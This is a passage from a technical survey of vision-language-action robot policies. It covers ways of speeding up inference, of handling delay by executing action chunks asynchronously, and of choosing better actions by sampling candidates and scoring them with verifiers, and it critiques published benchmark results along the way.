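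VLA-Perf also leaves out the delays from the camera and the motors. Ma and colleagues measured a delay of about two frames, or 67 ms, in an ordinary 30 Hz USB camera, and over 100 ms in the RealSense cameras that many robotics labs use. Replacing Thor with a B100 would save at most 49 ms by VLA-Perf's estimate, so for some robots a faster camera would reduce the total delay more.

### Faster software for the same model

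A plain implementation spends much of its time launching small GPU programs, called *kernels*, rather than doing the neural network's arithmetic. Ma and colleagues ran π0 on an RTX 4090 with two cameras and standard PyTorch software, and one inference took 106.5 ms. Each inference consists of more than a thousand kernels, and Python code has to launch each one. They recorded the sequence of launches once and had the GPU replay it, which roughly halved the time.

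They then simplified the calculations without changing the result. For example, two successive matrix multiplications with nothing in between can become one. This saved another 7 to 8 ms. They saved more time by fusing operations, so that the GPU does several calculations on a number before writing it back to memory, and by dividing the large multiplications more evenly among the GPU's processors. The final time was 27.3 ms. Ma and colleagues calculate a lower limit of 20.6 ms for this card, so little more time can be saved without changing the model or the number format.

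To test the whole system, Ma and colleagues had one gripper drop a marker pen and a second gripper, controlled by π0, catch it after a fall of about 30 cm. The second gripper caught the pen in all ten attempts. They note that a far simpler network could have learned this task, but the test shows that a model with billions of parameters can react in under 200 ms, including the camera and gripper delays. This is about as fast as the people who tried to catch the pen.

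This kind of tuning doesn't reduce the quality of the actions, but it makes the software less flexible. A recorded sequence works only if the inputs are always the same size, so Yang and colleagues pad every instruction to a fixed length. Some improvements also depend on the chip. Ma and colleagues divided one multiplication to suit the 128 processors of the RTX 4090, and engineers would have to redo that work for another card.

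Running the language model and the action expert at the same time also works on one chip and not on another. On the RTX 4090, computing speed limits the language model and memory bandwidth limits the action expert. Ma and colleagues ran them in parallel, with the action expert using results from an earlier image, and fitted 16 refinement steps instead of 10 into 32.7 ms. Yang and colleagues found this ineffective on Jetson computers, where both stages compete for the same memory bandwidth.

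Yang and colleagues' tuning helped more because the plain software was slow on these machines. They replayed recorded kernels, kept intermediate results in GPU memory and combined the refinement steps into one sequence. These changes cut π0.5's inference time from 1,421 to 271 ms on Orin and from 458 to 133 ms on Thor.

### Giving up precision, size or fresh images

Further gains require changes to what the robot computes. *Quantization* stores numbers with fewer bits, so the chip reads fewer bytes. In Jetson AI Lab's tests on Thor, π0.5 took 132 ms with 16-bit numbers, 54 ms with 8-bit numbers, and 49 ms when the language model used 4-bit numbers. The tests also switched compilers at the same time, which accounts for part of the improvement.

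Jetson AI Lab measured the loss of precision by comparing the output with that of the 16-bit model. The cosine similarity was about 0.9995 for 8-bit numbers and 0.995 for the mixture that includes 4-bit numbers. If the outputs have the same magnitude, they differ from the 16-bit output by about 3% and 10% of that magnitude. Adding 4-bit numbers therefore roughly triples the deviation, while saving 5 ms. The tests don't include any robot tasks, so they can't show whether a 10% deviation makes a gripper miss a cup.

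Using fewer refinement steps would speed up inference most on a Jetson. VLA-Perf estimates that cutting π0 from ten steps to five would save a quarter of the total time on a Jetson Thor but only an eighth on an RTX 4090. But with too few steps, the resulting movement may stay close to an average of several good ones.

A smaller model saves time in every stage. *TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large language model with a small text encoder and reduces the whole policy to 0.2 billion parameters. The policy runs in 31.2 ms on an RTX 4090 and needs less than 1 GB of memory. It succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on the LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. On four real tasks, its average success rate was 87.5%, about the same as π0.5.

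Xie and colleagues describe TurboVLA as eight times as fast as π0.5, but the 239 ms they measured for π0.5 is a slow baseline. Yang and colleagues ran π0.5 in 76 ms on the same type of card without special tuning. A fairer comparison would use tuned versions of both designs. After tuning, TurboVLA takes 7.4 ms, a little over a quarter of the 27.3 ms that Ma and colleagues achieved with π0.

LIBERO barely tests the language understanding that a smaller model might lose. When Xie and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a task number, success fell by only one percentage point. They acknowledge that TurboVLA isn't designed for open-ended commands such as "clean the room", so a planner would have to break these down for it. Fu and colleagues' tests of π0.5 with changed instructions showed that a large language model inside the policy doesn't guarantee language understanding either.

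Yang and colleagues kept the large model but ran parts of it less often. They added a small module that uses the language model's last output and the actions the robot is about to execute to predict the model's output after those actions, and gives the prediction a confidence score. When the score is high, the robot skips the image encoder and the language model and generates new actions from the prediction. This shortens the average cycle to 97 ms on Orin and 61 ms on Thor.

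A robot that skips the image encoder cannot react to anything new in the images, although Yang and colleagues call these figures reaction times. The prediction module doesn't receive new images either, so its confidence would presumably stay high if someone pulled a plate away. On LIBERO, where objects stay put unless the robot moves them, success averaged 96.3% with the method, compared with 96.8% when the robot stopped for a full inference each time. The method, previously called Jetson-PI, also worked on a real robot that folded clothes using another VLA. With Orin, the robot succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts at the three parts of the task, the same number as with an RTX 4090. Without the prediction module and faster software, it succeeded in 11 with Orin.

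### Memory, power and heat on the robot

A computer has to hold the whole model in memory to run it. π0 needs about 5 GB with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists 8 GB for its smallest current Jetson, the Orin Nano Super, 64 GB for the AGX Orin and 128 GB for the AGX Thor. On a Jetson, the operating system and other programs share this memory with the model. In Hugging Face's *Deploying Open Source Vision Language Models (VLM) on Jetson*, the smallest Jetson has room for only 256 tokens with one vision-language model, the number π0 uses for a single camera image, while the larger ones have room for 8,192.

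Thor has more than five times the memory of an RTX 4090, so it can hold much larger models, but it reads their weights no faster. The 16.7-billion-parameter version of π0 therefore fits on Thor but would produce only about two chunks a second.

Lower power consumption is the main reason to accept such a slow computer. Yang and colleagues list maximum power consumption of 450 watts for an RTX 4090, 130 watts for Thor and 50 watts for Orin. At those rates, the computer alone would drain a 500 watt-hour robot battery in just over an hour with the RTX 4090, almost four hours with Thor and ten hours with Orin. Yang and colleagues estimate that, with the motors included, a battery can last six times as long with Orin as with the RTX 4090. In Intel's own comparisons, its Core Ultra Series 3 processor runs π0.5 with up to 2.6 times the performance per watt of Orin and up to 1.3 times that of Thor.

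Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and a robot with little room for fans may have to run its computer more slowly to keep it cool. Published timings rarely reflect this slowdown. Jetson AI Lab set Thor to its highest power mode and locked its clocks at maximum speed. The timings in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) also come from Jetsons in their highest power mode, and they exclude the time for preparing the images and copying them to the GPU. When Yang and colleagues limited Orin to 30 watts instead of 50, the untuned π0.5 took 2.3 seconds per inference instead of 1.4.

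## Moving while the next actions are being computed

A robot that runs π0.5 synchronously with 25 actions per chunk moves for half a second, then stands still for about 90 ms while the workstation computes the next chunk. Asynchronous execution avoids the pause, but the workstation then computes the new chunk from an image taken before the latest movements, so the chunk may not continue them.

In Black, Galliker and Levine's example, the old chunk takes the arm above an obstacle and the new one takes it below. The model takes seven steps to produce the new chunk, and by then the arm is already on its way over. If the controller simply switches chunks, the target jumps from the upper path to the lower one in a single control step. The sudden acceleration can cause further errors because the training recordings contain nothing like it.

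An older remedy, *temporal ensembling*, executes the average of the actions that several overlapping chunks contain for the current moment. This smooths the transition between chunks, but the average of a path over an obstacle and a path under it can hit the obstacle.

### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's method, *real-time chunking*, makes each new chunk continue the old one. It borrows from image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. Here, the known part is the remaining actions of the old chunk. The method needs no retraining and works with any policy that generates actions by flow matching or by diffusion, a closely related technique.

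The software first estimates the inference delay d, in control steps, as the longest of the last ten delays. If the estimate were too low, the robot would still be carrying out old actions at steps where the new chunk was free to differ from them. The estimate has to cover everything from the camera to the outgoing command, as in *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), because timing only the model would make d too low.

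The robot is going to carry out the next d actions of the old chunk whatever the model produces, so the software freezes the first d actions of the new chunk at those values. After them comes a stretch where both chunks have actions for the same moments but the robot can still change course. There the old actions guide the new ones with a weight that decays towards zero, since actions planned further ahead are less certain. The end of the new chunk lies beyond the old one, and the model generates it freely. If H is the prediction horizon, s the execution horizon and i the position in the new chunk, counted from zero, the weight of the old chunk is

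W = 1, for i < d

W = c · (eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1), for d ≤ i < H − s

W = 0, for i ≥ H − s

For π0.5 on the stationary robot, H is 50, s is 25 and d is 6. The first six actions have a weight of 1. The seventh has a weight of 0.88, the sixteenth 0.19 and the twenty-fifth almost zero. The model generates the last 25 actions freely.

The decaying weights are needed because the freezing is only approximate. If only a few frozen actions guide the new chunk, their influence is weak, so the chunk may match them poorly and then turn towards the other side of the obstacle.

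At each refinement step, the software estimates what the finished chunk would look like, subtracts the estimate from the old chunk and multiplies each difference by its weight. It then works backwards through the network to find how to change the current numbers to shrink the difference, and adds this correction to v in the update rule. The formula for the correction's strength gives infinity at the first step, so Black, Galliker and Levine cap the strength at 5. With only five refinement steps, much higher caps made the chunks diverge.

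Working backwards raises the model's computation time from 76 to 97 ms, so the method for coping with delay itself adds about one control step of delay.

The execution horizon s has to satisfy d ≤ s ≤ H − d, where d is the inference delay in steps and H is the number of actions in a chunk. It can't be shorter than d because the next inference starts only after the current one has finished. After s actions, the old chunk must still hold enough actions to cover the delay, so s can't exceed H − d. For a 50-action chunk and a delay of 6 steps, s can be from 6 to 44. Together the two bounds require 2d ≤ H, so the longest delay a 50-action chunk can tolerate is 25 steps, or 500 ms at 20 ms per step. At that limit s has to be exactly 25, and there are no actions between the frozen half of the chunk and the free half. With any longer delay, the old chunk runs out and the robot needs some fallback.

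### Tests in simulation and on real robots

The simulated tests used the 12 Kinetix tasks, which run in a two-dimensional physics simulator. The policies control forces instead of positions, so they cannot hold still while they wait. Each chunk had eight actions, which limited the delay to four steps. Black, Galliker and Levine ran 2,048 rollouts for each data point.

Temporal ensembling did poorly even without delay, which suggests that these tasks often have several good movements whose average is bad. Real-time chunking held up best as the delay grew. It also did better than *bidirectional decoding*, even though that method generated 64 chunks each time and picked one that continued the old chunk well. With real-time chunking, success rose steadily as the execution horizon became shorter, so the robot could benefit from fresher images without moving jerkily.

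The real-world tests used two-armed robots running π0.5 on six tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding assorted laundry and putting dishes in a sink. To imitate a larger model or a distant server, Black, Galliker and Levine also added 100 or 200 ms of delay, which brought the total delay to about 11 or 16 steps. They ran ten trials per task in each condition, for a total of 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time.

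Throughput was the share of a task that the robot completed per unit of time. Real-time chunking showed no loss of throughput with either added delay. The synchronous robot's throughput fell linearly, as one would expect from the pauses. With an extra 200 ms of delay, it stood still for about 290 of every 790 ms. Temporal ensembling couldn't run at all with an added delay, because the arms oscillated so strongly that they set off the robot's protective stop.

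With real-time chunking, the robot finished tasks sooner than the synchronous robot did, even when Black, Galliker and Levine subtracted the synchronous robot's pauses from its time. It made fewer mistakes and so had less to retry. The difference was large for the match task, the only one that allowed no second attempts. Ten trials per condition is a small number, but the advantage in throughput was statistically significant at each of the two added delays.

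None of these six tasks has an object that moves by itself. They show that the robot can work smoothly with a delay of 300 ms, but provide little evidence of how it would respond to a rolling ball or a person's hand. Black, Galliker and Levine note that they tested legged locomotion, a faster setting, only in simulation.

### Teaching the policy to expect a delay

Physical Intelligence later moved the work from run time to training, as *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes. During training, developers take a recorded chunk, pick a random delay d, leave the first d actions clean and add noise to the rest. The network learns to reconstruct only the noisy actions. At run time, the robot fills in the d actions it is about to execute, and the network generates the rest without any backward computation.

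In the Kinetix tests, the training-time version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more, and the gap widened with the delay. At delays of zero and one step, it did very slightly worse. In the real-world tests, a newer model, π0.6, folded cardboard boxes and made espresso. The total delay averaged 108 ms with the training-time version and 135 ms with the original, but success rates and speed were about the same.

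The training-time version cannot use the decaying weights, because it can only continue from a fixed beginning. Developers must also choose which delays to cover before training. Black, Ren and colleagues trained with delays of up to 10 steps, or 200 ms on a 50 Hz robot.

Other groups have since adapted the method. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot that uses the training-time version. The policy predicts positions relative to the robot, which keeps moving during inference, so the software stores the robot's reference frame at each request and uses it to convert the prediction into fixed positions in the room. *NAT* (2026) extends the method to policies that generate actions token by token. The tokens follow the order of the movement, so the robot can start on the first actions before the model has finished generating the last. The actions under way become a fixed beginning for the next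 sequence.

### Predicting where the arm will be

Both versions of real-time chunking give the model the joint positions from the time of the image, although the arm will have moved by the time the new actions start. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out that neither version explicitly corrects for this. The *VLASH* method (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does, by predicting the joint positions at the end of the delay from the actions the robot is already set to carry out. If those actions are small displacements, the software adds them to the current joint positions, and if they are target positions, it takes the last one. The model then receives the old image together with the predicted joint positions.

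Tang and colleagues found that current VLAs make little use of joint positions, so this requires some retraining. They fine-tuned the models on examples that pair one image with the joint positions and actions from several later moments. Because the image stays the same, the model has to use the joint positions to predict the right actions.

With a delay of four steps on the Kinetix tasks, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of runs, compared with 51.2% for switching on arrival. The prediction came from running the simulator forward, which a real robot can't do, though Tang and colleagues added fresh noise to make it inexact. They also tested the methods on a real robot with π0.5, in games that leave no time for pauses. VLASH returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves, while synchronous control, switching on arrival and real-time chunking returned none. In 30-second rounds of whack-a-mole, VLASH averaged 28.8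 hits and real-time chunking averaged 11.

Tang and colleagues also give a formula for a robot's longest reaction time, which occurs when something changes just after the cameras have taken their images. A synchronous robot finishes the inference in progress (L), carries out the whole chunk (D) and runs another inference (L), for a total of D + 2L. A robot that starts a new inference as soon as the last one ends needs only 2L. With an H100 data-centre card, one camera image and 25 actions per chunk, the synchronous robot takes up to 546 ms and the other up to 46 ms, which is the basis for VLASH's headline claim of reacting 11.8 times as fast.

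Most of that gain comes from running inference continuously, which other methods can do too. Real-time chunking takes 97 ms in the same calculation, less than a fifth of the synchronous robot's time. VLASH gains the rest by avoiding backward computation. On an RTX 4090, Tang and colleagues measured 32 ms per inference for VLASH and 54 ms for real-time chunking. The difference of about 22 ms is close to what Black, Galliker and Levine measured.

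### Adding a small module to a frozen policy

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Action ControlNet*, assume that a delay rarely makes the policy misunderstand the task, because the old image still shows where a cup is, for example, and that errors arise only where two chunks meet. So they leave most of the policy unchanged and train a small added network, plus the last layer of the action head. The added network takes as input the actions the robot carries out during the delay and feeds a correction into the last block of the action head. About 20% of the parameters need training, compared with all of them for the training-time version of real-time chunking.

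On Kinetix, Action ControlNet's success rate averaged 79% over delays of one to four steps, compared with 80% for the training-time version, 72% for the original and 61% for switching on arrival. These figures are less precise than they look. For instance, real-time chunking did worse with a delay of one step (75%) than with two (80%). On the 50 tasks of Meta-World, another simulated benchmark, Action ControlNet and the training-time version both averaged 74%, and switching on arrival averaged 70%.

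Action ControlNet also had a shorter inference time on Meta-World, 91 ms compared with 134 ms for the training-time version. Guo and Guo explain that this is mainly because they built it on Evo-1, a lighter VLA, and ran the other two methods on π0. The success rates also come from different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect. On a real tabletop arm, Action ControlNet succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts and switching on arrival succeeded in 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

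### Finding out where the delay comes from

All of these methods depend on knowing the delay, and most include little more than inference time in it. In *Latency-Aware Vision-Language-Action Models (VLAs) with System Identification for Real-Time Robot Control* (2026), Chef Robotics, which builds robots for production lines, describes looking for the cause of shaking in a two-armed robot and finding three sources of delay.

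Inference took 55 ms with three camera images and 71 ms with four. The unsynchronised cameras added 5 to 30 ms. The third source of delay was in the training data. An operator records demonstrations by moving a leader arm, which a second arm copied with a lag of about 67 ms. Every recorded joint position is therefore two frames behind its command, and the policy learns this mismatch.

The three delays add up to between 127 and 168 ms, or four to five steps at 30 Hz. Chef Robotics gives the total as 3 ± 2 steps, so its central estimate looks a little low. The company trained its policy with delays in this range, using the clean-beginning method of Black, Ren and colleagues, while randomly varying the joint lag and camera timing.

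The jump in velocity between chunks fell by 64.9% and the jump in acceleration by 30.8%. But the baseline was a synchronous robot trained without any of these changes, so the figures combine the effects of asynchronous execution and the new training. Chef Robotics tested one robot on one kind of task and doesn't report whether the robot succeeded more often. It also acknowledges that the delays can change, for example when the graphics card heats up and slows down, and that the policy would not adapt.

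*FluxVLA Engine* (2026) notes that a chunk can join smoothly to the previous one and still exceed the robot's motion limits once the software has converted it to physical units. The platform therefore processes the actions again before sending them to the robot.

### An independent comparison

Developers usually find that their own method matches or beats the alternatives. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, which grew out of Ayoub Agouzoul's bachelor's thesis, compares four methods developed by others, using one code base for Kinetix and another for LIBERO. The methods are the two versions of real-time chunking, VLASH, and A2C2, which Sendai and colleagues proposed in *Leave No Observation Behind*. A2C2 leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small correction network that runs at every control step. This network receives the newest observation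 and the action that the old chunk prescribes for that step, and outputs an adjustment to that action.

On ten of the Kinetix tasks, A2C2 performed best at nearly every delay. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, it solved more than 90% of runs, while switching on arrival solved less than 40%. VLASH did better than real-time chunking at short delays. The training-time version of real-time chunking did better than the original at delays of about two steps or more, which matches Black, Ren and colleagues' own result. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, the original was barely better than switching on arrival.

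The methods also differ in how carefully developers have to choose the delays used in training. For the training-time version of real-time chunking, the choice hardly mattered on Kinetix. VLASH scored nearly ten percentage points lower at short delays when trained for delays of up to 15 steps than when trained for delays of up to four.

The second set of tests used the 40 LIBERO tasks and SmolVLA, a small VLA with chunks of 50 actions, with ten runs per task. Agouzoul measured inference times on an RTX 3090. The success rates are approximate:

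| Method | Success without delay | Success with a delay of 20 steps | Time per inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching on arrival | 61% | 10–12% | 405 ms |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% | 470 ms |
| Real-time chunking, training-time version | 57–60% | 25–33% | 403 ms |
| VLASH, trained for up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% | Not measured |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% | 412 ms, plus 7 ms for each further correction |

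A2C2 performed best at delays of four steps or more. Delay appears to have little effect on VLASH, but VLASH had an unfair advantage in these tests. The LIBERO actions don't add up to a position as they do on some robots, so Agouzoul followed the VLASH developers' code and gave the model the gripper's true future position, orientation and opening from the recorded demonstrations. A real robot doesn't have this information, and he describes the result as an upper limit.

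The LIBERO results for real-time chunking also call for some caution. The listed execution horizon is 50, the full length of the chunk, which leaves no overlap between chunks and violates the condition s ≤ H − d for any delay. An appendix lists an execution horizon of at least 10 for the original version, so that version may have received new images more often than the others. This could explain why it scored 14 points higher than plain switching even without a delay. A2C2 is the only one of the four methods that can use new images in the middle of a chunk, which helps most when the chunks are long.

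The comparison used only simulation, kept the delay constant during each run, and never combined a delay with an unfamiliar camera view. Agouzoul recommends the original real-time chunking when retraining is impossible and delays are short, the training-time version when chunks are short, and A2C2 when chunks are long. That advice fits the data, but only A2C2's good performance at long delays holds across both sets of tests without special explanation.

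### Separating delay from the execution horizon

*vla.cpp* varied only the execution horizon, running SmolVLA on the ten LIBERO-Object tasks with chunks of 50 actions and 50 episodes per setting. The policy succeeded in 82% of episodes when it executed one action per chunk, 98% with 16, 80% with 32 and 38% with all 50. New images evidently help, but so does following a chunk for several steps. The policy had no mechanism for joining chunks, unlike the Kinetix policies that kept improving as the horizon became shorter.

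The same developers tested the effect of delay alone. They ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 synchronously on a two-armed ALOHA robot and held back each finished chunk by up to two seconds. The robot succeeded in nine or ten of ten episodes at every setting and needed about the same number of actions. With ten episodes, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 72%, so the test could have missed a moderate drop. Still, even a very long delay of two seconds did no visible harm when the robot stood still while waiting and the objects did not move.

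Waiting for each chunk did slow the robot in another test, in which an industrial UR10e arm moved a cup into a basket with SmolVLA running on four different computers. A synchronous robot that executes S actions per chunk, Δt apart, with a delay of L before each chunk, carries out S/(L + SΔt) actions per second. As the delay rose from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, the actual rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second, and the share of time the arm spent waiting rose from 8% to 73%. Success varied between 12 and 15 out of 20 attempts with no clear trend, and all 27 failures happened when the gripper released the cup.

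For a robot arm working at a table where nothing else moves, asynchronous execution mainly saves time, and an engineer who doesn't need the speed can let the robot wait while its next actions are computed. The results from ping-pong and Kinetix apply to robots that can't wait.

### What a new image cannot change

A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. Suppose π0.5 runs with real-time chunking, as in Black, Galliker and Levine's tests, and a person's hand enters the scene just after the cameras have taken their images. With an execution horizon of 25 actions, the next images are taken 500 ms later, and the robot starts the first action computed from them at 620 ms. By then, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s has travelled 31 cm. By Tang and colleagues' formula, the synchronous robot would take at most about 680 ms to react, so real-time chunking removes the pauses but shortens the reaction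 time only slightly.

Starting a new inference as soon as the last one ends would cut the worst case to about 240 ms, or 12 cm. The execution horizon would then be six actions, and the graphics card would always be busy. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes starting inference in response to events, which could avoid some of this computation when nothing is happening. *RAVEL* (2026) shortens the delay itself. It keeps a queue of partly refined actions and refines the whole queue once per control step, so the next action always needs only one more refinement step before the robot executes it.

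The robot still carries out the frozen actions for six steps, or 120 ms. The model computed them from an earlier image, and the newer image can't change them even if it clearly shows the hand. VLASH and Action ControlNet don't remove this limit, because they predict or record the robot's own motion and add no new information about the scene.

A2C2 can adjust even the frozen actions, because its correction network receives an image at every step. The network learns from recorded demonstrations how far the policy's actions differ from the right ones. This training prepares it for a plate that has slid a little, but probably not for a hand that appears in none of the recordings. If the arm has to stop for the hand within those 120 ms, the command has to come from outside the policy.

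## Spending more computation on each action

Most of the techniques so far shorten the delay before a robot acts or limit the harm the delay causes. *Test-time computation* accepts a longer delay in return for a better decision. The policy's weights stay the same, but the computer does more work before the robot moves. It can sample several actions and choose one, steer the choice with an estimate of future success, write out reasoning, or predict what the scene will look like.

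Sampling several actions from a policy raises the chance that at least one is good. If each action is good with probability 0.3 and the samples are independent, the probability that at least one of N is good is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, which is 76% for four samples and 99.7% for 16. The robot still needs a way to select a good action from the samples.

### RoboMonkey

For this, *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) uses a *verifier*, a separate model that scores candidate actions. The policy is OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters that outputs one action per inference instead of a chunk. In each action, six numbers specify the gripper's shift and rotation, and a seventh opens or closes it.

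For each decision, OpenVLA samples five actions from the same image and instruction. A majority vote decides whether the gripper opens or closes. The software then fits a normal distribution to the other six numbers in the sampled actions and draws 16 new actions from it, which takes almost no time. The verifier, a vision-language model of about the same size as OpenVLA, scores all 16, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one.

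The verifier learned from more than 40,000 recordings of a WidowX robot arm. For each recorded situation, OpenVLA generated several actions, and software marked the one closer to the recorded action as the winner of each pair. This produced 20 million comparisons without any human labelling. Training adjusts the scores R so that they predict the winners:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A score difference of 2, for example, means an 88% probability that A is closer to the recording. (The full training rule also accounts for how much closer one action is than the other.) The verifier thus learns to recognise what the human operator did, which isn't quite the same as recognising what works. If the operator went over an obstacle, an equally good path under it counts as a large error.

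To find out how much sampling could help, Kwok, Agia and colleagues generated 10,000 actions for each of 1,000 recorded situations and picked the one closest to the recording. The remaining error e depends on the number of samples k roughly as

log e ≈ log a + b·log k, or e ≈ a·kᵇ

where a and b are fitted to each policy and b is negative. OpenVLA's error fell by 59.3% with 10,000 samples. If the law held exactly over that whole range, b would be about −0.1, so every tenfold increase in samples would cut the error by a fifth.

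This law assumes a perfect verifier, one that is given the correct action. With such a verifier, even choosing among about 100 completely random actions beats OpenVLA's single attempt. The learned verifier cut the error by 21% with 64 samples, whereas the law with b = −0.1 predicts a cut of about 33%.

On four familiar tasks in the SIMPLER simulator, RoboMonkey succeeded in 47.5% of attempts on average, nine percentage points more than OpenVLA alone. This comparison slightly favours RoboMonkey, because Kwok, Agia and colleagues tried several sample sizes and reported the best one for each task. They also tested each method on a real arm, with ten trials on each of four tasks that involved unfamiliar instructions or objects. RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of these trials and OpenVLA in 35%. With 40 trials per method, the true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 46 points.

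A third test used a policy and a verifier that had both been trained further for ten long LIBERO tasks. The success rate rose from 49.8% to 56.5% over 500 trials. The gain was 23 percentage points on one task and zero on two others.

Sampling and scoring 16 candidate actions takes about 650 ms on an H100, compared with 130 ms for a single OpenVLA action. The verifier accounts for more than half of the 650 ms. Drawing the candidates from a fitted distribution is much faster than sampling them all from OpenVLA, which would raise the total to about 1.07 seconds.

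### Doing without a verifier, or training a different one

A verifier is a second large model that needs its own training. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes MG-Select, which gets the scores from the policy itself. MG-Select works with policies that generate actions as tokens and therefore assign a probability to every possible token.

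MG-Select runs the policy a second time with the instruction and the robot's joint positions masked at random. It then measures how much the normal probabilities p differ from the masked ones q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q). Suppose the masked policy is split evenly between reaching for the plate and reaching for the napkin. If the normal probabilities are 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37, and if they are 55% and 45%, it is 0.005. A large divergence indicates that the policy is confident about this task, and MG-Select uses the divergence to choose among the candidate actions.

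Jang and colleagues report consistent improvements over the base policies in simulation and on real robots. The method needs no extra training in its basic form, though training the policy with some inputs left out improves the masked probabilities. But it uses confidence as a proxy for correctness, so a policy that assigns a high probability to putting the spoon in the bin would get a high score for doing so, even if the spoon belongs elsewhere.

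Jang and colleagues also object that verifiers fail in conditions they haven't been trained for. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirms this for RoboMonkey, which has the same lead author. Combining RoboMonkey's verifier with π0 reduced success on familiar tasks from 41.5% to 7.5%. The verifier was trained on OpenVLA's actions, which differ from π0's, and it scores actions one at a time, which breaks up π0's action chunks.

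Their replacement, CoVer, scores whole chunks and also varies the instruction. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model generates eight rewordings based on the scene, which takes about 11 seconds. For each new movement, the policy generates five chunks per rewording, 40 in total. CoVer scores every chunk against the user's original words. The software picks the rewording with the best average score, then the best chunk for that rewording.

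Scoring against the original instruction matters because rewordings can be wrong. One of the eight rewordings of an instruction to put a zucchini on a towel replaced the towel with a blue plate.

To compare verification with policy training, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues used the same reworded instructions either to train CoVer or to train π0 further. The test instructions were deliberately awkward, such as "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter." The average success rates in SIMPLER were:

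| Method | Four familiar tasks | Three unfamiliar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 with RoboMonkey's verifier | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| π0 trained on rewordings | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| π0 trained on rewordings, with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% |

CoVer beat the additional policy training by 13 points on familiar tasks and 12 on unfamiliar ones. The paper's headline gains of 22 and 13 points come from combining the two. Training the verifier took about a quarter as much computation as training the policy on the rewordings, but that saving is made only once, while the extra candidates require more computation for every chunk. The awkward instructions also suit a method built around rewording, so the result may not carry over to robots that understand the instruction but grasp badly.

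Kwok, Zhang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on three tasks from PolaRiS, another simulated benchmark, with 150 episodes per task. CoVer raised average success from 3.8% to 13.1%. Most of the gain came from scrubbing a pan, where success rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. Success at stacking blocks rose from zero to 0.7%. On two tasks with a real arm, CoVer's success rates were 30 and 60 percentage points higher than those of π0 trained on rewordings.

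### Why 16 samples fall short of 99.7%

Samples from one policy are not independent. Suppose the policy misinterprets the scene in 40% of situations and never produces a good action there, while in the other 60% half its actions are good. On average, 30% of its actions are good, but 16 samples contain a good action only 60% of the time, and 1,000 samples wouldn't help. Rewording the instruction is meant to get around this by changing how the policy interprets the task.

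Choosing among the samples introduces further errors. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues tested whether CoVer could tell recorded actions from randomly chosen ones. It accepted 78% of the recorded actions, and 76.5% of the actions it accepted were recorded. If the test contained equal numbers of each, CoVer accepted about 24% of the random actions.

A verifier with these rates would accept about 3.7 good actions and 2.7 bad ones from 16 candidates that each had a 30% chance of being good. A robot that chose at random among the accepted actions would pick a good one 58% of the time, nearly twice the 30% without a verifier but far below 99.7%. Picking the highest-scoring action should do better than choosing at random, but near misses from the same policy are probably harder to reject than random actions.

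Sampling more candidates can even make the result worse, because each one is another chance for the verifier to overrate a poor action. Suppose one candidate has a true value of 0.6, the rest have 0.3, and the verifier's scores have a typical error of 0.2. With three weaker candidates, the largest overestimate averages 0.17, so the best-looking of them scores about 0.47 and the good candidate usually wins. With 15, the largest overestimate averages 0.35, so the best-looking one scores about 0.65, which is above the good candidate's true value. More samples therefore do harm when they add chances for error faster than they add good actions.

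Kwok, Agia and colleagues found that V-GPS, an earlier method, made worse choices beyond eight samples. RoboMonkey's verifier kept improving up to 64 samples.

### Steering with an estimate of success

Unlike RoboMonkey, V-GPS scores actions with a *value function*, which estimates how well the rest of the task will go if the robot takes a given action now. In principle, this could favour an action that is better than the recorded one. But a value function is harder to learn, because an action's consequences may not show until much later in the task. In Kwok, Agia and colleagues' real-world trials, OpenVLA with V-GPS succeeded in 30% of attempts, slightly less than OpenVLA alone.

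Several newer methods combine the two kinds of score or use them differently. The verifier in *VeriSpace* (2026) compares fine geometric differences between candidates and estimates whether each one brings the task closer to completion. *Hume* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds value-guided selection into the slower part of a two-part VLA. *ParallelWorld* (2026) describes RoVer, which uses its scores to refine the candidates as well as rank them.

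*Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) reduces the influence of any one overrated action by executing a weighted average of eight candidates instead of the highest-scoring one. But as with temporal ensembling, the average of several good movements can be a bad movement, unless one candidate scores much higher than the rest.

### Predicting the future as video

A robot could also judge an action by its predicted result. Some models take the current scene and a possible action and predict what happens next. The software then has to search many actions for one with a good outcome, which is slow.

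*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamZero, a model developed at NVIDIA that predicts a single future instead of searching among alternatives. DreamZero is built on a video-generation model with 14 billion parameters. It uses flow matching to generate a short video of the future and, at the same time, the actions that would produce it.

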